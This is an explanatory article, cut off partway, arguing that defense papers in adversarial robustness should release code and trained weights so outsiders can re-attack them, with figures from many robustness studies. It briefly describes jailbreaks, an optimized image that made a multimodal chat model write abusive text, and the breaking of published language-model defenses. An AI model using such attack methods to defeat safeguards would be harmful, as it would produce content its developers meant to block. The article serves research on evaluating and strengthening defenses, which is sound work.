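# Releasing code and trained weights to make adversarial robustness claims checkable

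## What a robustness claim says and why outsiders must be able to attack the model

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep working correctly on inputs built to make it fail, which are called adversarial examples. A defense is any change to a model, its training or the handling of its inputs that is meant to make adversarial examples harder to find. Papers that propose defenses report how well the defended model withstood attack, and many of those reports have proved wrong once other researchers attacked the same model. To carry out these attacks, researchers generally want the authors to release the code that runs the defense and the trained weights.

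The standard example comes from image classification. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a picture and added a faint pattern computed from the classifier, a network called GoogLeNet. The pattern shifted each value in the picture by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. The two pictures look the same to a person. GoogLeNet classified the original as a panda and the altered copy as a gibbon, according to the labels in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), which reprints the example.

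Language models have the same weakness. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested chat models that accept images as well as text. When they asked for a vile letter to a neighbor, the model wrote a polite one. When they attached an image whose pixels they had optimized for the purpose, the model wrote a page of insults. Text alone can also get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, and a prompt that does this is called a jailbreak.

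### Threat models and robust accuracy

No model withstands an attacker who may do anything. Someone free to replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon will always get "gibbon". A defense paper therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows about the defense. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, links the threat model to falsifiability, because without one either no experiment can contradict the claim or a trivial one does. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute the claim. If a paper claims robustness to changes of Euclidean length up to 1.5, an attack that makes larger changes may be useful research, but it does not refute the paper.

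A robustness claim is a statement that a given model keeps a given accuracy, or for a language model a given refusal rate, against every attack that the threat model allows. For classifiers the usual measure is robust accuracy. Write *f* for the model, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ) for the test inputs and their correct labels, and Δ for the set of allowed changes. Then

$$\mathrm{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\{\,i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta\,\}\Bigr|$$

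Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst allowed change. For small color images, the set of allowed changes, Δ, commonly includes every change that alters each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range.

Refusal rates are harder to define precisely. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that researchers almost never limit the prompts an attacker may write, so there is no equivalent of Δ, and that another language model, which can be wrong, often judges whether an answer is harmful. They add that even the bounded image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. The reasoning below uses images because the counting is exact for them. It also applies to refusals, though what counts as a successful attack is more open to dispute.

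### Why a failed attack proves little

Robustness is hard to verify because the definition covers every permitted variant of an image. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, has 32 by 32 pixels and three color values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. Under the 8/255 limit, each value can take up to 17 settings, so a single image has up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, permitted variants. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly under such limits is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. Random sampling doesn't help much either. Carlini and colleagues calculate in their 2019 guide that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

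Researchers therefore run attacks, which are search procedures for a harmful change inside Δ. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can check this by feeding the altered image to the model and seeing the wrong label. If an attack fails, either no harmful change exists or the search missed it, so the share of images that survive is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified methods prove, for particular inputs, that no allowed change succeeds. This gives a lower bound, which is often far below the true value. Occasionally the two bounds are close. For one model trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a proven lower bound of 93.32% and an upper bound from attacks of 93.96%. Most defenses have only an upper bound.

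Researchers can measure how often an attack misses adversarial inputs that exist. In a 2023 paper, Carlini and colleagues took fragments of Wikipedia text and used brute force to find short strings that, when placed before a fragment, made the language model GPT-2 continue with a rare word. Every test built this way had at least one known solution, so an attack's failure on a test was not evidence that the model was robust. They then ran two published attack algorithms on the same tests. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA solved 3.1%. When the attacks could manipulate ten times as much text, the rates rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%.

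Suppose a paper tests its defense on 10,000 images, and its own attack, A, succeeds on 4,000 of them (counting images that the model gets wrong without any change). Robust accuracy is then at most 60%. Someone else runs a different attack, B, on the same model and succeeds on 5,500 images, which alone would give a bound of 45%. Both attacks succeed on 3,700 images, only A on 300, and only B on 1,800. Together they succeed on 5,800, so the bound drops to 42%. Averaging the two separate bounds would give 52.5%, which is too high because a real attacker can try both methods on each image and keep whichever works. Combining attacks also lowered the bound in Croce and Hein's study, where the best single attack left one model with 20.44% robust accuracy and four attacks combined left it with 18.50%. The defense's own paper had reported 52.4%.

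Further attacks can lower the bound but not raise it. If a third attack defeats no more images, the bound stays at 42% and confidence in it grows a little, depending on how good the third attack was and how much it differed from the first two.

### Reproduction and re-attack

The example shows the difference between two ways of checking a result. Reproduction means rerunning the authors' evaluation and getting the same numbers, while re-attack means testing the same model with attacks the authors did not run.

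The checkpoint is the saved file of the model's trained weights. The defense code builds and runs the defended model, including any processing of its inputs. The evaluation code is the program, with its attack settings, that produced the paper's robustness numbers. An artifact is anything released with a paper so that others can run it, including code, checkpoints, data and generated attack inputs.

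Suppose a reader downloads the artifacts in the example, reruns attack A, and counts 4,000 defeated images. This confirms that the model keeps 60% accuracy against attack A, and it shows that the reader has the same model the authors tested. The claim that the model keeps 60% accuracy against every allowed attack is still false, because attack B has already lowered the bound to 42%. Reproducing the result of a weak attack therefore doesn't support a claim about all attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for attack implementations, makes the same point about the tools, warning that guarantees derived from flawed attacks may be invalid.

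### Access, adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

The attacker's access to the model limits what a re-attack can achieve. With white-box access, the attacker knows the code and weights, and can observe the model's internal states and compute its gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish two grades of black-box access. In one, the attacker also sees the model's scores for each possible answer, and in the other, the attacker sees only the final answer. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse.

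Most strong attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. Projected gradient descent, the most common of them, repeatedly takes a small step in that direction and moves the result back into Δ if it falls outside. Gradient masking is a property of a model or its evaluation code that interferes with such attacks without making the model robust. It can arise by accident. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 classifier whose scores were so extreme that the computer rounded almost every entry of the gradient to zero, leaving the attack without a usable direction. Dividing all the scores by a constant made the attack work again without changing any of the model's decisions.

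Finding a repair like that takes knowledge of the particular defense. An attack designed for the defense under test is called an adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe how they developed such attacks in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. For each defense, they read the paper for possible weak points, studied the source code for more, built an attack on the suspected weakness and revised it after each failure. They conclude that nobody can automate this process, because no single strategy would have worked on all the defenses they studied.

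Automation does supply a floor. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model:

- APGD-CE is projected gradient descent with a step size that adjusts itself, and it maximizes cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search toward chosen wrong labels with a different error measure, one that rescaling the scores does not affect.
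- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
- Square Attack uses no gradients and changes the image by random search, guided only by the model's scores.

An image counts as defeated if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein recommend the set as a minimal test for new defenses and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

### The argument for giving others the model

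The case for release rests on four premises, of which two need evidence.

1. A robustness claim concerns one particular function, the one that the defense code and the checkpoint compute together. This follows from the definition, where *f* is fixed.
2. Testing that function is open-ended: no finite series of failed attacks establishes the claim. This follows from the size of Δ, and certified defenses are the exception, to the extent of what their authors have proved.
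3. The authors' own tests have often been too weak. This is empirical.
4. Substitutes for the function, such as a written description, a retrained copy or answers to queries, allow only weaker tests. This too is empirical, and it may hold for some defenses and fail for others.

If all four hold, then people other than the authors need the function itself in order to test the claim properly.

Defenses usually claim white-box robustness, meaning robustness against an attacker who has the weights. All thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues examined make this claim. An outsider without the weights cannot act as that attacker and can test only the weaker claim of robustness to black-box attacks.

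A good deal of evidence already suggests that authors test their defenses too weakly. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined, although nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate the failure rate across the literature. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a broader sample of 49 models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, but the gap exceeded ten percentage points for only 13, about a quarter. For language models, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses and exceeded 90% attack success against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success.

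Even careful authors can overestimate a defense's robustness, because a bug in the attack makes the defense look better. In most engineering, a bug makes the reported result worse, so the author goes looking for it. Carlini and colleagues observe in their 2019 guide that attacks very often fail only because someone made a correctable error in applying them, and that authors who have spent months building a defense easily take the failure as good news.

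The need for outside attacks does not by itself require publication, because authors can submit a checkpoint privately to a leaderboard's maintainers for testing. Access to the files also does not guarantee that anyone will use them. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted about one re-evaluation paper for every ten defense papers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) credits outside researchers with bypassing more than 50 published defenses, mostly for images, and argues that the same is unlikely to happen with language models because attacking them takes too much time and computing. Nasr and colleagues broke the 12 defenses they tested later that year. This counts only partly against the prediction, because their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who can run attacks that most academic groups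 lack the resources for.

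## What to release, and why a description or a retrained copy is not enough

The advice to publish code and weights came from researchers who had tried to test defenses without them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. The defenses' creators had argued that they withstand an attacker who knows the weights. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated six completely and one in part. They had complete source code for only four of the nine, and they rebuilt the defenses themselves. Carlini and colleagues report in their 2019 guide that the rebuilding took five times as long as the security evaluation.

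Section 6.2 of the 2018 paper explains how to make a robustness claim testable. The claim should be specific. The paper's example claim gives an accuracy (90%), a limit on the change to each pixel value (0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1) and the attacker's knowledge (full white-box access). The description of the defense should be complete, including every hyperparameter (a setting that researchers choose and the model does not learn). Releasing source code and a trained model is, in the paper's words, "perhaps the most useful method of making testable claims".

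Section 2.6 of the 2019 guide repeats the advice and explains why. Conference papers are often limited to eight pages, which is too short for every detail, so the source code becomes the definitive reference for the algorithm. Trained models matter just as much, especially when other researchers lack the resources to train their own. The released model should be the one that produced the paper's numbers, as far as the numerical software permits, because results on another model are hard to compare with the paper. The guide also asks for installation instructions that list all dependencies, and for a one-line script that runs the whole defense on an input.

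An unreleased model may be as robust as its authors believe, but other people have no good way to check. The guide lists a missing release among the flaws that can completely invalidate a robustness claim, which is too strong if read literally.

### The parts of a release

The defense code turns a checkpoint into a working model. A checker who has only the checkpoint must guess the network's structure, the scaling of the pixel values and any processing before or after the network. Small mistakes in these steps can change results, as happened in RobustBench, the public leaderboard and model collection that Croce and colleagues maintain. Their program for testing classifiers on corrupted photographs resized each image to 256 by 256 pixels and then cropped it to 224 by 224, although the images already had the right size. When they removed the two steps in May 2022, the top two models on the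 leaderboard for that test swapped places, even though the weights had not changed.

An adaptive attack also depends on the defense code. Some defenses clean an image before classifying it, using a step that has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues attack such a defense by running the real cleaning step to compute the model's output, but computing the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. This approximation works because the cleaned image looks much like the original. The attacker still has to run the real step and, if the defense makes random choices, know how it makes them.

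If the checkpoint is missing, the checker has to train a new model, as happened with the image defense SABRE. It is hard to tell whether the new model can substitute for the original, and the evidence appears further below.

The evaluation code is most useful for reproducing a paper's results, since people who re-attack a model bring their own attacks. If their numbers disagree with the paper's, they can also check the code to see whether the original attack had a bug or too few steps. Even two sound implementations of the same kind of attack can give different results. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured a 42.3% error rate for one of their models under projected gradient descent with an earlier paper's setup, and 43.2% with their own implementation. Poorly chosen settings can change an attack's success rate by orders of magnitude,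 according to Carlini and colleagues, who therefore ask authors in their guide to report all the settings, how they chose them and, above all, the number of steps.

A list of software versions takes a minute to produce. Without one, a checker who can't install the code, or who gets a slightly different result, cannot tell whether the software or the defense is at fault, and old research code often stops running. Even with the versions fixed, a program can fail if it relies on files stored elsewhere. RobustBench warns that its stable version 1.0 may fail to download the models automatically, and recommends the latest code instead.

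The one-line script should take an input, run every part of the defense and return the prediction. Authors don't always have such a script, because they mostly want to run their whole evaluation as fast as possible. A newcomer needs a simpler script, even if it is slower, to be sure of attacking the complete defense and to confirm any result. RobustBench comes close to providing this for the models in its collection. One line of code takes the model's name, the dataset and the threat model, then downloads the weights and builds the classifier.

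The generated attack inputs are the altered images or prompts that the authors' attacks produced. Anyone with the model can confirm that each one stays within the threat model and causes an error, without rerunning the attack. These inputs also let readers combine results from different attacks. In the earlier example, attack A defeated 4,000 of 10,000 images and attack B defeated 5,500. Calculating the combined bound of 42% required knowing which images each attack had defeated, which a paper that reports only totals does not include. For CIFAR-10, a complete set of 10,000 altered images takes about 123 megabytes at four bytes per value.

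Copyright can complicate releasing the altered images. RobustBench users have to obtain the ImageNet photographs separately because of their license, and altered copies would raise the same problem. Authors could publish only the changes, which anyone who has the photographs could add to them.

### What each level of access allows

A checker who has less access than the threat model grants the attacker can test only part of a robustness claim. Athalye and colleagues list what a defender might reveal or withhold: the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and training data, the randomness used at test time, and query access. They argue that a convincing threat model gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access.

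| What the checker has | Tests it permits | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Looking for gaps and contradictions in the reported results; attacking a copy built from the description | Every test of the authors' model |
| Defense code, no checkpoint | Reading the code for weak points and bugs; attacking a retrained copy | The robust accuracy of the authors' model |
| Query access, final answers only | Measuring ordinary accuracy; transfer attacks; attacks that need only the predicted label | Exact gradients and internal states |
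| Query access with scores | The same tests, plus attacks guided by the scores, such as Square Attack | Exact gradients and internal states |
| Defense code and checkpoint | Running AutoAttack in full; adaptive white-box attacks; switching off parts of the defense; checking a certificate | Claims about the training method, which require new training runs |

A careful reader can sometimes find a problem from the paper alone. One of the nine ICLR defenses, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its reported accuracy was 80% under a white-box attack, but 67% on images made to fool a different model. The white-box attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much, because it had more information about the model. Athalye and colleagues took the reversal as a sign of gradient masking. A reader could tell from these numbers that the white-box attack was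 weak, but not how robust the model was.

A checker with query access can attack the original model. In a transfer attack, the checker builds a similar model as a substitute, finds inputs that fool it and tries them on the target. The guide recommends making the substitute as close to the target as possible and training it on the same data, so a published description or code makes this attack stronger. Other attacks search by trial and error. One of them, the Boundary Attack, needs only the predicted label, and according to Carlini and colleagues it often finds changes about as small as those from the best white-box attacks.

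The guide estimates that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet under the 8/255 limit generally converge in fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps, while a black-box attack may well take over 100,000 queries. At 100,000 queries per image, testing 1,000 images would take 100 million queries. Attacks without gradients also tend to do badly against models that behave randomly, and a checker who sees only outputs will struggle to tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the search was poor.

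### How much a retrained copy can differ

Suppose the authors publish their code and settings but no checkpoint. The obvious solution is to train the model again and attack the copy.

Many of the strongest defenses use adversarial training, in which the training program repeatedly attacks the current model and adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the attacked images correctly. A run may last hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training set, and the program can save a checkpoint after each one, so one run can produce many candidate models.

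Rice and colleagues tracked how robust these candidates were. In their main experiment, they repeated a CIFAR-10 training run by Madry and colleagues and tested the model against ten steps of projected gradient descent. The run reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs. The model kept improving on the attacked training images while getting worse on the attacked test images, which Rice and colleagues named robust overfitting.

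They found it on all four datasets they tried. The figures below convert their error rates to robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel value | Best checkpoint | End of training | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

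The ImageNet result at the end of training is less certain than the others, because accuracy varied widely over the last five epochs. With limits on the Euclidean length of the change, the drops were 1.2 to 5.7 points on the three smaller datasets and 31.8 points on ImageNet.

Rice and colleagues picked the best checkpoints by their performance on the test images, which makes those checkpoints look better than they are, though apparently only slightly. When they instead chose a checkpoint for a smaller CIFAR-10 network using 1,000 held-out training images, they got 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

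Rice and colleagues also reran TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, from its public code. The original paper reported 56.6% robust accuracy, and the best checkpoint in the rerun reached 55.9%. When they trained to the end of the longer schedule used in the Madry experiment, the final model had 49.4%. Someone who had the right code but missed the stopping point would have ended up about seven points below the published figure.

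The stopping point is one setting among many. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings behind 21 versions of adversarial training for CIFAR-10. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300, and the batch size (the number of images processed before each adjustment to the weights) from 32 to 256. For weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small, nine papers used 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001.

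Pang and colleagues then trained models that differed in one setting at a time, and kept the best checkpoint from each run so that the stopping point would not confuse the comparison. For a large network called WRN-34-10, lowering the weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 had these effects:

| Weight decay | Accuracy without attack | Under ten-step projected gradient descent | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
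| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |

Ordinary accuracy barely changes, so a checker who retrains the model and compares its ordinary accuracy with the paper's would conclude from the match that the copy was faithful, even though its robust accuracy could be off by six or seven points. Batch size can have the same effect. Raising it from 128 to 512 without adjusting the learning rate left this network's ordinary accuracy at about 86% but cut its accuracy under projected gradient descent from 56.60% to 50.17%. Scaling the learning rate with the batch size recovered most of the loss.

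Other settings hardly mattered. For example, the networks store running averages of their internal signals, and papers differ on how to handle these averages while generating attacks during training. For WRN-34-10, this choice changed AutoAttack accuracy by only about a quarter of a point. But nobody checking a paper can know in advance which omitted settings are harmless.

There is also good evidence that retraining can give consistent results. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained one CIFAR-10 model five times with the same settings. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.35%, plus or minus 0.12 points, so chance differences between runs were tiny compared with the effects of weight decay or stopping time. But the five runs came from one team with one program and one set of generated training images, and an outsider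 working from a paper has none of these. The result suggests that retraining can work when the release includes the complete training program, data and stopping rule.

Even then, two models with the same percentage can differ. Both can classify 63% of the test images correctly under attack but fail on different ones, and another attack can work better on one model than the other.

### When a retrained copy fails

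Suppose a paper reports 57% robust accuracy without releasing a checkpoint. A checker trains a copy, runs the paper's own attack and measures 49%. The authors reply that the checker trained for too long, and experiments by Rice and colleagues show that this alone could account for the gap. The checker trains again, stops earlier and gets 50%. The authors then ask about the weight decay. They may well be right every time, but the checker needs another training run to test each one-sentence reply.

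A retrained copy can also be more robust than the original model. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of the original 0.0002, its AutoAttack accuracy rose from 51.85% to 54.64% in one comparison with all other settings equal. A copy may therefore withstand a new attack that would succeed against the model in the paper.

Researchers have still refuted robustness claims convincingly with retrained or rebuilt copies. Athalye and colleagues did this for thermometer encoding. They first ran the original paper's attack on their own version of the defended model and got the 80% accuracy that the paper had reported. Their new attack then reduced the same model's accuracy to 30%. Matching the published result first makes it much harder to argue that the copy was defective. Some doubt remains, because two models can do equally well against a weak attack and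 differently against a strong one.

The size of the failure matters too. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Rice and of Pang, unfavorable settings lowered robust accuracy by several points but left the model fairly robust. Such settings do not explain the fall to zero that Athalye and colleagues found for several of the ICLR defenses. This reasoning is riskier on ImageNet, where training too long was enough to reduce robust accuracy to 14.5% under one threat model and 5.2% under another.

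Missing weights can also force an attacker to change the defense. PixelDefend, another of the nine, uses an image-generating network called PixelCNN to clean up its inputs. Athalye and colleagues used the related PixelCNN++ because a trained one was available, and adjusted its output to fit. They reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with 46% in the original paper. The substitution probably doesn't explain a gap that large, but a result of 40% would have been open to dispute.

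A checkpoint settles most of these disputes because both sides can examine the same model, but it doesn't show whether the training method is any good. Pang and colleagues warn that judging methods by their released code or checkpoints can underrate those trained with poor settings. Such comparisons can also overrate new methods. Rice and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training, stopped at the right time, matched the gains of virtually all the recent improvements on it. To test whether a new method caused an improvement, a checker needs the training program to train models with the new and old methods under equal conditions. A paper that claims both a robust model and a better method should release the training program along with the checkpoint.

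### What a release costs

Sharing a checkpoint takes far less work than recreating it, although authors sometimes object that a proper release is expensive. A checkpoint normally stores each of the model's parameters in four bytes. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives 267 million parameters for WRN-70-16, a common choice for leading CIFAR-10 defenses. The file is therefore about 1.07 gigabytes, which takes about a minute and a half to download over a 100-megabit connection.

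Wang and colleagues trained a model of this type to 70.69% robust accuracy. The run lasted 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images each, or 100 million images counting repeats, and the program attacked each image before learning from it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that such attacks make a training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training took so much computation that Wang and colleagues could not measure the variation between runs for every experiment. A checker could save money with a shorter run, but would get a different model. With the same architecture but only 400 epochs, smaller batches and 1 million generated images instead of 50 million, Wang and colleagues reached 65.54%.

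The strongest model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. At the processor speed they assume elsewhere in their paper, that would take one H100 about 660 hours at full speed, which real training does not sustain. The training data included 300 million generated images, or about 920 gigabytes uncompressed. The RobustBench package lists this model first for CIFAR-10, as a 94-layer WideResNet with 73.71% robust accuracy. Extrapolating from the parameter counts of the smaller versions gives about 365 million parameters and a 1.5-gigabyte file. Anyone can download it and the Wang model through RobustBench, so the amount of computation needed for training has not stopped these two teams from sharing their trained models.

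Testing a downloaded model can be quick. In RobustBench's tutorial, an older CIFAR-10 model has 58% robust accuracy on 50 images under projected gradient descent, and two of the four AutoAttack methods lower this to 52% in 17 seconds. A test on 50 images can expose a defense that fails completely, though it is too small to estimate robust accuracy reliably.

The comparison favors release even more for language models. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens, the pieces of text the model reads. By this estimate, training Llama 7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²² operations, some 40 times the figure for the CIFAR-10 model. Its weights take up 27 gigabytes at four bytes per weight.

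The work of preparing and maintaining a release is a more serious burden. Research code often contains abandoned experiments, file paths that work on only one computer and steps that someone ran by hand. Cleaning it up can take weeks, and that work counts for less in an academic career than another paper. Once the code is public, strangers write in with installation problems. Someone also has to maintain the files, as the download failures at RobustBench show. A large study has more models than anyone will ask for. Rice and colleagues trained over 75 and released a selection, favoring the large networks that take longest to train.

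Most of that expense belongs to a polished release, and a robustness check doesn't need one. The minimum is:

- the checkpoint behind each main robustness number in the paper
- the defense and evaluation code as it ran, with the attack settings
- the list of software versions
- a short script that loads the checkpoint and classifies one input

Authors who still have a working setup could probably prepare the release in a day or two. They can use an existing file host and state that they offer no support. Untidy code will irritate readers, and some will misread it, but it still records what the defense does. Authors who wait a year may find that the student who ran the experiments has left and nobody remembers which file produced which number.

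Without a release, everyone who checks a defense has to repeat work the authors have already done. Suppose that attacking a defense takes a week and, as in the 2018 study, rebuilding it takes five times as long. Two independent teams would then spend a total of ten weeks on rebuilding, before any retraining, because the authors didn't spend a couple of days preparing a release. A release saves time for others but not for the authors, which is a good reason for them to resent the request and for conferences and funders to offer something in return.

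Researchers can reasonably object that cleaning up code, supporting users and publishing every model in a study would take too much time and money, but that objection is weak when applied to uploading one checkpoint and the program that runs it. Some models are secret or dangerous to publish, and a larger budget would not solve those problems.

### Certified defenses

The proof for a certified defense concerns a particular set of weights, and a program usually carries it out separately for each test image. Readers can check the general theorem from the paper, but they need the weights and code to check that the theorem's conditions hold for the model and that the program has no bugs. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks where both are possible, but add that the guarantee holds only if the proof is correct.

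Rounding can make a certificate false even when its mathematics is right. Proofs often treat the model's calculations as exact, but computers store numbers with limited precision. For example, a toy classifier might take one input, a brightness *x* between 0 and 1. It adds 8,388,608 to *x*, subtracts the same number, and answers "bright" if the result is above 0.25. In exact arithmetic the result is always *x*. If an image has *x* = 0.52 and changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.031) are allowed, every allowed image has a brightness above 0.48, so the proof that the answer stays "bright" is valid.

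When the classifier runs with ordinary 32-bit numbers, the computer rounds the sum, because this format can represent only whole numbers between 8,388,608 and 16,777,216. With *x* = 0.52, the sum rounds up, the final result is 1 and the answer is "bright". With *x* = 0.49, which is an allowed change, the sum rounds down, the final result is 0 and the answer is "dark". The certificate therefore fails, although the same classifier would have satisfied it with 64-bit numbers.

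The example is artificial, but extreme values also occur in real classifiers. Rounding had erased most of the gradient in the CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein repaired. Whether rounding can break a particular certificate depends on the size of the weights, which a checker can find in the checkpoint, and on the order of the calculations and the number format, which are in the code.

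## How to check a robustness claim from the released files

Tests of a robustness claim take anywhere from minutes to weeks. Running the quick ones first makes sense because the checker can stop as soon as one disproves the claim.

The k-Winners-Take-All defense, which Xiao, Zhong and Zheng presented at ICLR 2020, went through most of these tests in public. It keeps only the largest signals in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero. A slight change to the image can alter which signals are kept, and the model's scores then jump. The gradient is accurate between jumps but does not show where the next jump is, so it is a poor guide for an attack. Xiao and colleagues designed the defense to do this. They also released trained models, so others could check whether the models were robust or only hard to attack with gradients.

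### Matching the files to the claim

Authors sometimes replace a checkpoint without changing its name, so a checker should record the commit, which identifies one exact version of a code repository, and the checkpoint's hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if any byte changes. In *AutoAttack*, the documentation of their attack program, Croce and Hein (2020) link one checkpoint by its commit. Jin and Rinard, who created the checkpoint, had reported 71.22% robust accuracy, but Croce and Hein measured 1.35%. When results differ that much, both sides need to know exactly which file the new number describes.

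The hash identifies the file but doesn't show that the file produced the paper's results. To test that, the checker runs the model on the unaltered test images and compares its ordinary accuracy with the published figure. If the checkpoint and the 10,000 images are the same, the two figures should match almost exactly. Small rounding differences between processors might change the answer on one or two images, which would shift the accuracy by 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points.

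A difference of half a point usually means the setup is wrong. The checker may have scaled the pixel values incorrectly, left out a processing step or downloaded a different checkpoint. Such mistakes are not evidence against the authors. A match in ordinary accuracy is not conclusive either, because the weight-decay experiments by Pang and colleagues showed that models with nearly equal ordinary accuracy can differ by six points in robust accuracy.

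Many papers measure robust accuracy on only part of the test set, to save time. If a model's true robust accuracy is *p* and the authors draw *n* images at random, the standard error of their result is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When robust accuracy is 60% on 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. A checker who uses the full test set, or a different 1,000 images, could easily get a result two or three points from the paper's even if nobody made a mistake. If the released files list the 1,000 images, the checker can use the same ones and expect a close match.

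Croce and Hein warn in their documentation that a reported figure may also come from a different model trained with the same defense. This could easily cause confusion with k-Winners-Take-All. Croce and Hein tested a DenseNet-121 network, for which the k-Winners-Take-All paper reports 52.4% robust accuracy when each pixel value changes by at most 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, for which the same paper claims 50.0% with a limit of 8/255. An attack on one model doesn't refute the figure for the other.

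Models that make random choices need several runs. Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly submitted the same unaltered image to a defense based on generative classifiers and found that it misclassified the image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could beat the defense by resubmitting the image until it made a mistake. The claim therefore has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets, or two careful checkers may get different numbers.

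### Rerunning the authors' attack

The next test is to run the released evaluation code with the paper's settings. Attacks often start from random points, so the result can vary a little unless the code fixes the random seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices. In Croce and Hein's documentation, the reported robust accuracy matches the accuracy measured with AutoAttack to the hundredth of a point for seven of the 44 CIFAR-10 models in the main list. The reported figures for those seven probably also came from AutoAttack.

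If the rerun gives a higher robust accuracy than the paper, the attack is weaker than it was for the authors, perhaps because a software library has changed. The checker should fix this first, since every later comparison depends on a working attack. If the rerun gives a lower robust accuracy, the checker should save the altered images, reload them, confirm that every change is within the limit, and classify them again. Images that are within the limit and still misclassified count against the claim, even if nobody can explain why the authors missed them.

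Reproducing a paper's reported number doesn't show that its attack was strong, because the reproduction repeats any weaknesses in the original evaluation. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All ran its attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without repeating them from other starting points. Some of the attacks minimized the Euclidean length of the change, although the claim was about the largest change to any pixel value.

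### Testing the attack

Before designing a new attack, a checker can look for signs that the existing attack is failing. Three tests for this need only small changes to the evaluation code.

The simplest check is to run the attack for longer and from more starting points. Croce and Hein ran ordinary projected gradient descent on the DenseNet-121 for 100 steps from five starting points. This left robust accuracy between 34.19% and 36.32%, depending on the step size, which refuted the claim of 52.4%.

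Extra steps can also fail to strengthen an attack with a poor step size. Croce and Hein attacked a model by Wang and Zhang using 100 steps and five starting points, and varied only the step size. Robust accuracy was 61.40% with the smallest steps and 38.23% with the largest, compared with the 58.6% reported in the original paper. A checker who used small steps and saw the result level off might have concluded that the claim was sound. A stable result shows only that more steps no longer improve that attack, and a different attack may still succeed.

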